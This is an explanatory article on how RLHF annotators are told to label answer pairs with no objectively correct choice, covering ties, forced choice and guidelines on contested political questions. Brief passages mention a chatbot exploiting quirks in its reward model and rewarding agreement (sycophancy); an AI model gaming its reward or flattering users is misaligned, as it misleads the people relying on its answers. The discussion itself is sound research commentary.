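# Forced-choice labelling in RLHF: what annotators are told to do when no answer is objectively correct

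## What is a preference label, and when is there no correct answer to label?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads a prompt with two or more answers and marks which answer is better. The developer collects many thousands of these marks and uses them to train the model to give the kind of answer people tend to prefer. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, then to text summaries, and around 2022 to general-purpose chatbots.

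A preference label records a prompt, two answers to it, and which answer the annotator chose. If the prompt asks for a date or a sum, the annotator should choose the correct answer. But Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. His example is two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Some labelling projects let annotators record a tie or skip a pair like this, while others require them to pick a winner.

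### From prompt to trained chatbot

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step. The process starts with prompts, most of which came from people using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The team's contractors wrote the rest. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and these differ because its output is partly random.

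A contractor ranked between four and nine of these answers from best to worst. Each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. The team told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number, the score. Training adjusts it until the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, which limits how far training can push it toward answers that score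 well only because of quirks in the reward model. No person judges the answers at this stage, so the annotators' choices affect the chatbot only through the reward model's scores.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from labels to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

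Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, rising to 88% at two points and 95% at three. For each pair in the data, training lowers $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the winner's score and $r_l$ is the loser's. This loss shrinks as $r_w - r_l$ grows.

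The formula assumes that every answer has one quality score, the same for all readers, and that people's choices vary randomly, with odds that depend only on the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the odds unchanged, so they can be the same for two excellent answers as for two terrible ones. Lambert similarly notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer to a prompt may be wrong.

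The formula also requires the odds to multiply across pairs. If people favour A over B at odds of three to one, and B over C at two to one, they must favour A over C at six to one. This rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The formula allows only two outcomes, "A" and "B", whose probabilities add up to one, so a tie has no probability of its own. The nearest it comes to a tie is 50%, which is the result both when everybody is indifferent and when two equal camps disagree fiercely.

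Lambert traces the single score to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), which shows that one number per option can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms. He argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, and combine many qualities into one figure. The formula can still be useful when its axioms fail. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the new annotators 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on, and two annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. One score for everybody therefore carries a good deal of information. But these figures are averages over all kinds of prompt, so they don't show how well the score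 works on prompts that divide people.

### The necklace, and five kinds of "no right answer"

One such prompt, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie. One answer to this prompt is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The other is 53 words long and says that the choice depends on personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs that split the annotators and classified this one under verbosity, meaning that readers differed over how much detail they wanted.

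Most people would say that the necklace question has no right answer. They could mean at least five things by it.

An annotator who chooses "tie" could mean that the two answers are equally good. This is common with prompts that have many valid replies. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) gives the example of proving that there are infinitely many primes, for which at least 200 proofs exist. An annotator shown two sound and equally clear proofs has no reason to prefer either, so "tie" is accurate.

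Each answer may also be better in a different respect. The long necklace answer gives the reader more to think about, and the short one takes less time to read. This is easy to confuse with the answers being equally good, but a small improvement to one of them shows the difference. If two answers are equally good, correcting a spelling mistake in one should make it the better answer. But a reader torn between detail and brevity will probably still be torn after a spelling mistake in the long necklace answer is corrected. The annotator has no rule for weighing one strength against the other. A developer can supply one, and the choice of rule can change the label. The InstructGPT team, for example, had annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

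The prompt may also be underspecified, so that it has several reasonable readings. A user asking about a necklace may not mention that it is for her sister, who only wears silver. Kirsten and colleagues cite "Recommend me a good book", where the best reply depends on age, interests and language. In an example from *Diverging Preferences*, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a piece of database software. One answer describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other just prints a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues found underspecification behind roughly a fifth of the disagreements they examined. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the instruction gives too little context to show what the speaker wants, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. With ambiguity,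 there is often a right answer relative to what the user had in mind, and a clarifying question would find it, but the annotator usually has nobody to ask.

A contested question remains open even after the user has explained everything. Another MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other starts listing methods. People who know the same facts about animals can disagree here because they hold different values, so the label depends on which annotators the project hired. Differences in taste have the same effect in a milder form. Annotators also split over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

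Finally, the question may have a correct answer that the annotator cannot check. In one example from HelpSteer2, a second dataset that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, a standard problem in number theory. One answer proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. An annotator who has never studied number theory may see two fluent replies and have no basis for choosing between them.

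This last case differs from the others because it has a correct answer, so the label can be false. An annotator who picks the sieve has made a mistake that a number theorist could correct. Better-informed annotators should converge on the right answer here, but they may stay as divided as before on the pet question. "Tie" is accurate for two equally clear proofs, but in the sieve case it records ignorance as equality, and the honest response would be "I can't tell". The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random error around a real difference in quality. This fits the sieve case fairly well, provided fluent mistakes do not fool most annotators in the same direction, but it fits the pet question badly.

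Real prompts can fit more than one of these cases. The necklace question is underspecified and partly a matter of taste, and one of its two answers is more detailed while the other is shorter. The label records which answer the annotator chose, but not which of these considerations decided the choice.

### How common such prompts are

InstructGPT's contractors tagged prompts as well as ranking answers, and their tags give a rough count, for one early project, of prompts that may have no correct answer. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 7.7% asked for opinionated content, 1.1% asked for a moral judgement and 7.9% were ambiguous. In the test set, 11.2% asked for opinionated content and 0.8% for a moral judgement. Small differences between these figures mean little, because the tags changed during the project and not every prompt received every tag. The figures are also historical,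 since they describe people trying out a developer's tool before ChatGPT existed.

Even then, prompts with many good answers were far more common than contested ones. Ouyang and colleagues classified about 57% of their prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming.

Newer counts use broader categories. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week of February 2025, by whether the replies rested mainly on facts or needed significant interpretation. The model classed 308,210 (44%) as subjective, and human reviewers found the sorting 94% accurate in a sample. "Subjective" here covers much more than moral or political questions, and a good part of the 44% is probably ordinary drafting and advice. The most common values in Claude's replies were helpfulness and professionalism, and in more than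 half of the subjective conversations the user stated no value.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sorts short English prompts to GPT-4 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, into 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended ones. About three in four are open-ended, but the sample excludes prompts longer than 200 characters, and so leaves out detailed requests that might have a narrower range of good answers. The counts suggest that prompts with more than one acceptable answer are common in chatbot use. They don't separate out contested questions, so they can't show whether those have become more common since 2022.

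### Two meanings of "forced choice"

Forced choice, in the strict sense, is a labelling rule under which the annotator must prefer one answer and cannot record a tie. The rating scale often enforces this rule. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has "tie" in the middle, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used in early work on Claude, which has no middle because it has an even number of points. The annotator can still choose the mildest grade of preference, but developers commonly reduce the grades to a winner and a loser before they train the reward model, which removes the difference between a weak preference and a strong one. Allowing annotators to skip a pair does not let them record a tie either, because a skipped pair gets no label.

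Some papers use "forced choice" more loosely. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) apply it to any rating task in which the rater must select a single option from a list, and their standard list for comparing two answers is win, tie or lose. The later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, keeps this usage. A clearer name is single-option rating. Guerdan and colleagues contrast it with a response set, in which raters select every option they consider reasonable. If raters must answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic, a rater who finds both answers defensible still has to pick one. The researchers prove that nobody can tell from the picks alone how many raters found both defensible, even if no rater makes a mistake. Adding "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both answers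 seem reasonable, makes that number recoverable.

That proof concerns the limit of one selection per item, so it is not direct evidence about what happens when a project removes the tie option. MultiPref illustrates the difference between the two meanings of forced choice. Its annotators could call the necklace pair a tie, so their choice was not forced in the strict sense. It was still forced in the loose sense, because they could not say that "tie" and "the short one is slightly better" both seemed reasonable.

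## What do the instructions say when neither answer is better?

Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, gives annotators two chatbot answers and a slider from 1 (answer A is much better) to 8 (answer B is much better). The slider has no midpoint, so he adds, "If you think the two responses deserve a tie, pick either 4 or 5." A 4 counts as a slight preference for A, and a 5 as a slight preference for B.

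Lambert doesn't tell annotators how to choose between 4 and 5. He tells them to favour the answer they personally find more useful, but an annotator who thinks the answers deserve a tie has already applied that test. He also lists faults to look for, such as a sentence that breaks off, an answer that only promises to do the task, or one that turns into an invented conversation between an AI and a human. Faults like these probably decided many comparisons between the chatbots of 2023, but they don't help an annotator choose between two complete and competent poems about a goldfish.

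The rule also makes ties impossible to identify later. A 4 can come from someone who slightly prefers A, or from someone who sees no difference and happened to click left of centre, so a developer can't remove the ties without also removing the slight preferences.

Annotators can also do some light research or skip the task if they don't know the topic. Lambert's example is a request for a conversation between Harry Potter and Hermione, given to someone who has never heard of them.

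### InstructGPT's rules for close calls

Lambert drew partly on OpenAI's public guidelines for InstructGPT, but OpenAI's contractors could record ties. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. The InstructGPT team encouraged them to tie answers of similar quality.

The team published an excerpt from the instructions for its final evaluations that covers close calls. Contractors judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and on most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. A more helpful answer could still win if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. For example, a travel itinerary that is far more detailed than another should probably win even if it gives a museum's closing time as 5:30 instead of 5:00.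 A similar error in advice about when to take a medicine would matter much more.

When two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, such as a false claim in one and an insulting remark in the other, the contractor had to decide which was more likely to harm an end user and rank that one lower. If the task didn't make this clear, the contractor had to mark the answers as tied. For borderline cases in general, the team suggested that contractors ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

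The customer-assistant test produces a winner for the gold-or-silver necklace, where neither reply is false or harmful, but the winner depends on the contractor. Someone who likes a shop assistant to talk through the options will pick the long reply, and someone in a hurry will pick the short one. The explicit order to mark a tie doesn't cover this pair, because it concerns answers with different faults. But contractors were also generally encouraged to mark ties, so one could still have tied the two replies if they seemed similar in quality.

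The team gave a firmer tie-break in a separate test of toxic language. Contractors ranked several continuations of the same opening words by how respectful and how plausible they were. When all the continuations were plausible, contractors had to rank a slightly less toxic one above a slightly more plausible one.

All these rules come from the final evaluations. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, so they may have handled close calls differently. At one stage they also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the team later dropped the question because it required too much speculation. Contractors have to speculate in a similar way when they apply the evaluation rule about harm to an end user, although they can call a tie if they can't decide.

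The team then dropped the ties before training the reward model. If a contractor sorted nine answers into three groups of three equals, the team would drop nine of the 36 pairs. The tied answers stay in the data because each still forms pairs with the answers ranked above or below it. The reward model therefore learns roughly where tied answers rank, but the training data has no label marking them as equal.

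### Ties as 50% labels

OpenAI had already worked on a project that used ties in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They pressed the left or right arrow key to pick the clip in which better things happened, the up arrow for "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and the down arrow for "can't tell" if they didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate.

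The "tie" button was for clips that seemed equally good, and the "can't tell" button was for clips the contractors couldn't compare. For a task in which a robot had to keep a pendulum upright, the researchers warned contractors to expect many ties, because the pendulum had often fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", because it was often off the side of the screen. They left the "can't tell" pairs out of training and gave each tie a soft label, with a 50% chance of each clip being preferred.

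With a soft label of 50%, the loss for a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

The loss for a tie is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to about 1.13 when they are two points apart. Training on a tie therefore pulls the scores together. If the contractor has to name a winner, training on the same pair pushes the scores apart, because the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 as the winner moves two points ahead.

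In some experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the contractors with a program that knew the true game score and declared a tie whenever both clips scored zero. They say ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. They also reduced ties by giving contractors tie-break rules. For a hopping robot, contractors compared how far it moved to the right and, if the clips were roughly level, how high it was. Such rules were easy to write because the researchers knew what they wanted the robot to do.

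*WebGPT* (2021) describes the same use of ties for written answers, which came from a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. Contractors compared two answers on a five-point scale with "Equally good" in the middle, and the team treated ties as soft 50% labels. It merged "much better" with "better", so training used only three outcomes.

The WebGPT contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison, compared with three to five seconds for the video clips. They checked whether the sources supported each claim, then compared the answers using a rough order of priority. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question, whether it gave additional help, how coherent it was, and how much of it was irrelevant. Under this order the necklace answers might not tie, because the longer one gives more additional help, which ranks above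 coherence and relevance. But the team also told contractors to use their best judgement, so they didn't have to follow the order strictly.

### Graded preferences

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. Annotators rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, and could express indifference. The researchers listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and generally gave more weight to those near the top. They told annotators that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another, and that annotators would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

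The published loss for this reward model requires a winner in every comparison, so it can't use an indifferent label without modification. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels, which are just short of indifference, improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but keeping them was still better than leaving them out. An annotator with low confidence may still see a small difference, so this result doesn't show that a forced choice between two equal summaries would help.

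Agreement rates between annotators also depend on how ties are counted. Annotators agreed with researchers about 73% of the time on the summaries used for training, and 74% of the time on WebGPT's answers. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons in which either person was indifferent, while the WebGPT team counted a tie against a preference as half an agreement.

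*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose one to continue with. In ordinary conversations they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In "red-teaming" conversations, where they tried to make the model misbehave, they chose the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let them rely on their own intuitions about what these words meant, though it told them that "lying isn't helpful".

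Anthropic then kept only the comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest available, and treated them as wins and losses of equal weight. On an eight-point scale, the weakest preferences are the two middle points, which is where Lambert's annotators have to put their ties. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to choose a reply every time, but if they saw no difference and clicked one of the two middle points, their choice was not used to train the reward model.

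*Llama 2* (2023) describes a different approach to near-ties. Meta's annotators chose an answer and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest grade combines a negligible difference with uncertainty, which Christiano and colleagues had kept separate. The two are distinct, since an annotator can be unsure about two answers that differ a great deal.

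Meta kept these grades in training by adding a margin to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m)$$

Here $m$ is large for pairs with a clear winner and smaller for similar pairs. If $m$ is 1, the winner has to lead by one point before the loss falls to the level it would have at equal scores if $m$ were 0. A weak preference therefore still pushes the scores apart, but less strongly than a clear one.

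The reward model may have learned little from the weakest labels. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the company's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they called it significantly better, but only 54.7% when they called it negligibly better or were unsure, compared with 50% for guessing. The small advantage over guessing could come from slight but real differences in quality, or from habits that many annotators share when they have no strong view.

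At least when judging safety, Meta's annotators could also mark both answers as unsafe, but they still had to choose between them. Pairs marked this way made up 35% of the safety data and stayed in the dataset with a winner.

A year later Meta took the opposite approach to near-ties and discarded them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators again had four grades, but the lowest was now "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure. Meta trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". Annotators could also edit the chosen answer to produce a third, ranked above the other two, so they could create a clear winner when both original answers were mediocre.

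MultiPref, the public dataset with the necklace question, allows ties. Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, also allows ties and offers the verdict "both are bad". The table lists the options in the main projects and what each did with ties and weak preferences.

| Project | Scale | Tie option | Skip or "both bad" option | Ties and weak preferences in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
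| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Left or right clip | Yes | "Can't tell" | Ties as 50% labels; "can't tell" left out |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Nine points of confidence | Yes, as indifference | Space for concerns about the question | Low-confidence labels kept |
| *WebGPT*, 2021 | Five points | Yes | Flag for bad questions, later removed | Ties as 50% labels |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Marks from 1 to 7, then a ranking | Yes, encouraged | Skip if the task is very unclear | Ties dropped |
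| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, 2022 | Eight points | No | – | Weakest preferences dropped |
| Lambert's instructions, 2023 | Eight points | No, pick 4 or 5 | Skip if the topic is unfamiliar | Not specified |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Four grades | No | "Both unsafe" as an extra label | Kept, with a smaller margin |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | Four grades | No | Annotators may edit the chosen answer | Two lowest grades dropped |
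| Arena | Choice of two answers | Yes | "Both are bad" | Mainly used to rank chatbots |

InstructGPT, Anthropic's project and Llama 3 gave annotators different labelling screens, but all three removed the closest comparisons from the training data. Llama 2's annotators followed much the same rule as Llama 3's, yet its reward model was trained on every near-tie. Knowing whether annotators had a tie button is therefore not enough to tell what the reward model learned from.

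### Skipped prompts and unclear questions

A skip button usually deals with a problem in the question or in the annotator's knowledge, such as a prompt that makes no sense or a number theory question that the annotator can't check. It doesn't fit the question about disciplining a pet, which the annotator may understand well and have firm opinions about.

Several projects have discouraged skipping. Christiano and colleagues told contractors on the Atari tasks to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, and asked them to play the game for five minutes before starting, which would have removed some of the confusion. The WebGPT team at first let contractors flag a question that didn't make sense or shouldn't be answered, then skip the rest of the comparison. The team removed the flag towards the end of the project because it felt contractors were overusing it.

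For one of its evaluations, the team gave new contractors shorter instructions that kept a similar checkbox, and asked them to use it sparingly. If a question had several reasonable readings, contractors had to choose the most likely one and judge both answers by it. If the right answer depended on when someone had asked the question, they had to accept any answer that was accurate at some point in the previous ten years. Under the 2021 instructions, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were therefore all valid answers to a question about the current US president.

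These rules let contractors finish the comparison, but they can hide the fact that a prompt is underspecified. Two contractors may read it differently and choose different answers, and their labels will look like an ordinary disagreement about quality. In its evaluation instructions, the InstructGPT team instead counted a request for clarification as helpful when the user's instruction was too confusing, and warned contractors against answers that assumed facts the user hadn't given.

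Another solution is for the annotator to write the prompt, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. They knew what they had meant, so they had less need to guess. But Lambert reports in his textbook that researchers still don't know whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers. The concern is that this may encourage sycophancy, because people may reward a model for agreeing with views they put into the prompt. Lambert credits this concern to a question from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

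In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had tightened the rules on skipping for contractors who rated answers from its chatbot, Gemini, through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. Previously, they could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, in coding or mathematics for instance. The new guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could now skip only if something was missing, such as the prompt or answer, or if the material was harmful and required a special consent form.

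Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. If so, the case concerns evaluation and isn't direct evidence about the labels used to train Gemini's reward models. It still shows what a project can lose when it restricts skipping. A contractor who knows no chemistry can still say which of two answers is better organised. That is useful if Google records it as an opinion about organisation, but if it goes into an overall score without the contractor's note, it looks the same as a chemist's judgement.

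### What is public about recent models

Most of these documents are several years old, and little has appeared since about how developers of current frontier models instruct their annotators. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of such data.

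Part of the reason may be commercial. Lambert explains that a developer usually buys preference data from a specialist company, and the two agree on the instructions under contract. The instructions can be long and cover many unusual cases. His public example is still OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT.

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and its *Example RLHF guidelines* gives some idea of what such a company offers its clients. The document is a template, so it doesn't show what any particular developer asked for. Annotators rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and the steps for ranking include no rule for ties. Annotators must also explain the ranking in writing and describe any trade-off they made, such as preferring a more accurate answer that could do some harm. A developer could learn from this explanation that a choice was close, which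 the ranking doesn't show.

In one version of the template, annotators also write the prompts. Mercor tells them to keep the prompts open-ended and avoid yes/no questions, to get detailed responses. This probably makes it more common for neither answer to be clearly better.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, is more informative about contested questions. The team attached notes to each pair of answers, including how objective and controversial it was, what qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging it. Human annotators and language models received essentially the same overall guideline, except that the team removed the passages on web search for models that couldn't browse. The controversy score lets a developer find contested pairs later, but it doesn't determine which answer should win.

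Developers also collect preferences from people who have read no guidelines. Lambert shows a ChatGPT screen with two replies and a request to choose the one he preferred. The replies were very similar in content, and he uses them to illustrate how noisy such data can be. He adds that researchers have not thoroughly studied how small changes to such a screen affect people's responses.

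## How do the instructions treat moral and political questions?

A developer can make one answer to a contested question the correct choice by writing a rule about what a good answer looks like. For example, OpenAI told the people who rated ChatGPT's answers to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", according to its post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). An annotator comparing two answers about abortion can follow this rule by choosing the one that describes the main views over the one that defends a single view, without knowing whether abortion should be legal.

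Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to "Should euthanasia be legal?" Answer A argues that it should be, because adults have a right to decide how their lives end. Answer B explains how the law differs between countries and gives the main arguments on both sides. If the annotators go by personal opinion, the 60 who favour legalisation might choose A, and the 40 who oppose it might choose B because it at least includes their arguments. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this split gives A a score about 0.4 points higher than B. If 40 annotators favoured legalisation and 60 opposed it, B would be ahead by the same amount.

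Under the rule, annotators should choose B whatever they think of euthanasia. If 95 of the 100 do so, B leads by about 2.9 points. The other five have made a mistake, and a supervisor can point to the sentence where A takes a side. The rule makes one label correct, as in the sieve example, without answering the question about euthanasia.

The rule settles this pair because only one answer takes a position. In the MultiPref pair about disciplining a pet, one answer rejects physical discipline and the other lists methods, so arguably both break the rule. Two equally balanced answers would both follow it. In either case, an annotator who has to pick a winner needs another reason and may rely on personal opinion.

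Developers could also require something other than balance. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) considers a chatbot that refuses to discuss such questions and one that adapts its answer to the user's position. The researchers object that refusals make a chatbot less useful on important topics, and that adapting to the user can create an echo chamber. They prefer a chatbot that describes the main viewpoints, following Wikipedia's policy of representing significant published views fairly and in proportion. But a developer who wanted refusals could require them just as easily, and annotators would then have to choose a refusal over a balanced answer.

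### OpenAI's guidelines of 2023

OpenAI published its post on 16 February 2023, after users complained of politically biased answers. It said it couldn't predict everything people would ask, so it described a few categories of request to its reviewers and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. It met the reviewers weekly to answer questions about the guidelines. It also told them not to favour any political group, and called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features".

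OpenAI released an excerpt from the guidelines with the post. Kopytoff (2023) reports in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the guidelines were dated July 2022 and updated in December, shortly after ChatGPT's release. One part covered "culture war" topics such as abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. According to the text reproduced in The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, the chatbot should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, and break politically loaded questions into simpler informational ones where possible. It should not side with a party or judge one group as good or bad. Rappler quotes OpenAI as wanting to avoid trying to "take the correct viewpoint on these complex topics".

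If a user asked for "an argument for using more fossil fuels", the chatbot should instead write one without qualifiers. The correct label therefore depended on the prompt. Annotators should prefer a one-sided case for fossil fuels to a balanced answer if the user asked for the argument, but not if the user asked whether the world should burn more of them. OpenAI made an exception for ideas and actions that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide and slavery. The chatbot could describe what historical figures had said in favour of these, but could not argue for them in its own voice.

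Critics had accused ChatGPT of liberal bias partly because it refused to write in favour of fossil fuels. When OpenAI published the guidelines, readers could see that the refusal broke one of OpenAI's rules.

### The Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF. According to a copy of the draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in that form but had based parts of it on earlier RLHF documentation.

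Two of OpenAI's default behaviours in 2024 were "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI illustrated the second with a user who insists that the Earth is flat after the assistant has explained the scientific consensus. The ideal reply was "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" The non-ideal reply called the flat Earth a misconception that goes against well-established evidence. An annotator who followed this example would reject a reply for repeating a fact. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it raised the question of how a model should avoid reinforcing misinformation.

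By October 2025 OpenAI distinguished more firmly between kinds of question. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should answer factual questions with the best-supported evidence and discuss matters of taste casually. On moral questions it should generally give relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, unless the question concerns a fundamental violation of human rights. Users can ask for one-sided arguments, and developers who build on OpenAI's models can set a viewpoint in advance.

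| Request | Reply that follows the October 2025 Spec |
|---|---|
| "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, with no stance |
| "Should slavery be legal?" | A clear statement that slavery is wrong |
| "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" | A plain yes |
| A request to argue for limiting buildings to three storeys | The one-sided argument |
| "Do you believe in affirmative action?", after a developer has asked for an opponent's point of view | An answer against affirmative action |

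The 2025 version also includes a user who writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." A reply that the user is entitled to an opinion and that the assistant isn't there to convince anyone counts as a violation. In 2024, OpenAI had called almost the same sentence ideal as a reply to the flat-Earth user, who had not asked for counterarguments. An annotator would need to know the current examples to label either case correctly.

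Annotators also cannot just choose whichever answer covers more sides. OpenAI wants each view to get attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the compliant reply is a warm yes, and a reply that dwells on the nation's unfinished work is a violation. OpenAI also rules out refusing to discuss a polarising topic, which it considers "itself a form of agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the rules on objectivity and on not avoiding topics were already in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec.

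The Spec can still leave an annotator with two equally compliant replies. OpenAI gives two such replies to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the assistant says it has no opinions but offers to present varying perspectives. In the other, it calls the topic complex and summarises what proponents and critics think. The objectivity rule gives no reason to prefer either, so an annotator who has to choose between them must use some other standard. OpenAI gives the chatbot itself more freedom in forced choices. If a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it may say that it is flipping an imaginary coin and that the coin has landed on "YES".

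*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains OpenAI's reasoning further. The assistant can adjust its tone or style to fit the context, but only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. OpenAI also argues that smarter models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values when no moral answer is universally accepted. The post presents the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, written mainly for human readers, rather than an account of how OpenAI produces the behaviour. It therefore leaves open how much of a current model's balance comes from human labels.

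Anthropic's early constitution was a list of principles that a language model used as its labelling standard. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* explains that the model compares answers using principles such as "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless". This principle requires the model to choose one answer but doesn't define what a good political answer is.

Anthropic has since published more specific guidance in Claude Opus 4.7's system prompt, which is the text the model receives at the start of a conversation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces the part on even-handedness. Under this guidance, Claude should be cautious about sharing personal opinions on political topics still under debate, and may decline to share them, as a professional might in public. If a user asks Claude to defend a position, it should give the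 best case that the position's defenders would make.

This prompt steers the model while people are using it, so it isn't a labelling instruction, but it favours much the same kind of answer as OpenAI's Spec. However, Anthropic tells Claude it need not deny having opinions, whereas OpenAI's Spec gives "I don't have any opinions on that" as an example of a good reply.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

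Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call instructions of this kind prescriptive. The developer chooses one belief, writes it into the guidelines, and asks annotators to apply it whether or not they share it. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. The researchers consider neither approach superior, but argue that a project should choose one. Otherwise, the labels neither record people's beliefs in a usable way nor reflect one belief consistently.

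Much of the guidance for preference data, including Lambert's instructions and InstructGPT's, combines rules about faults with an appeal to the annotator's own preference. When two annotators disagree under instructions like these, a developer can't easily tell whether one has misapplied a rule or they have different preferences.

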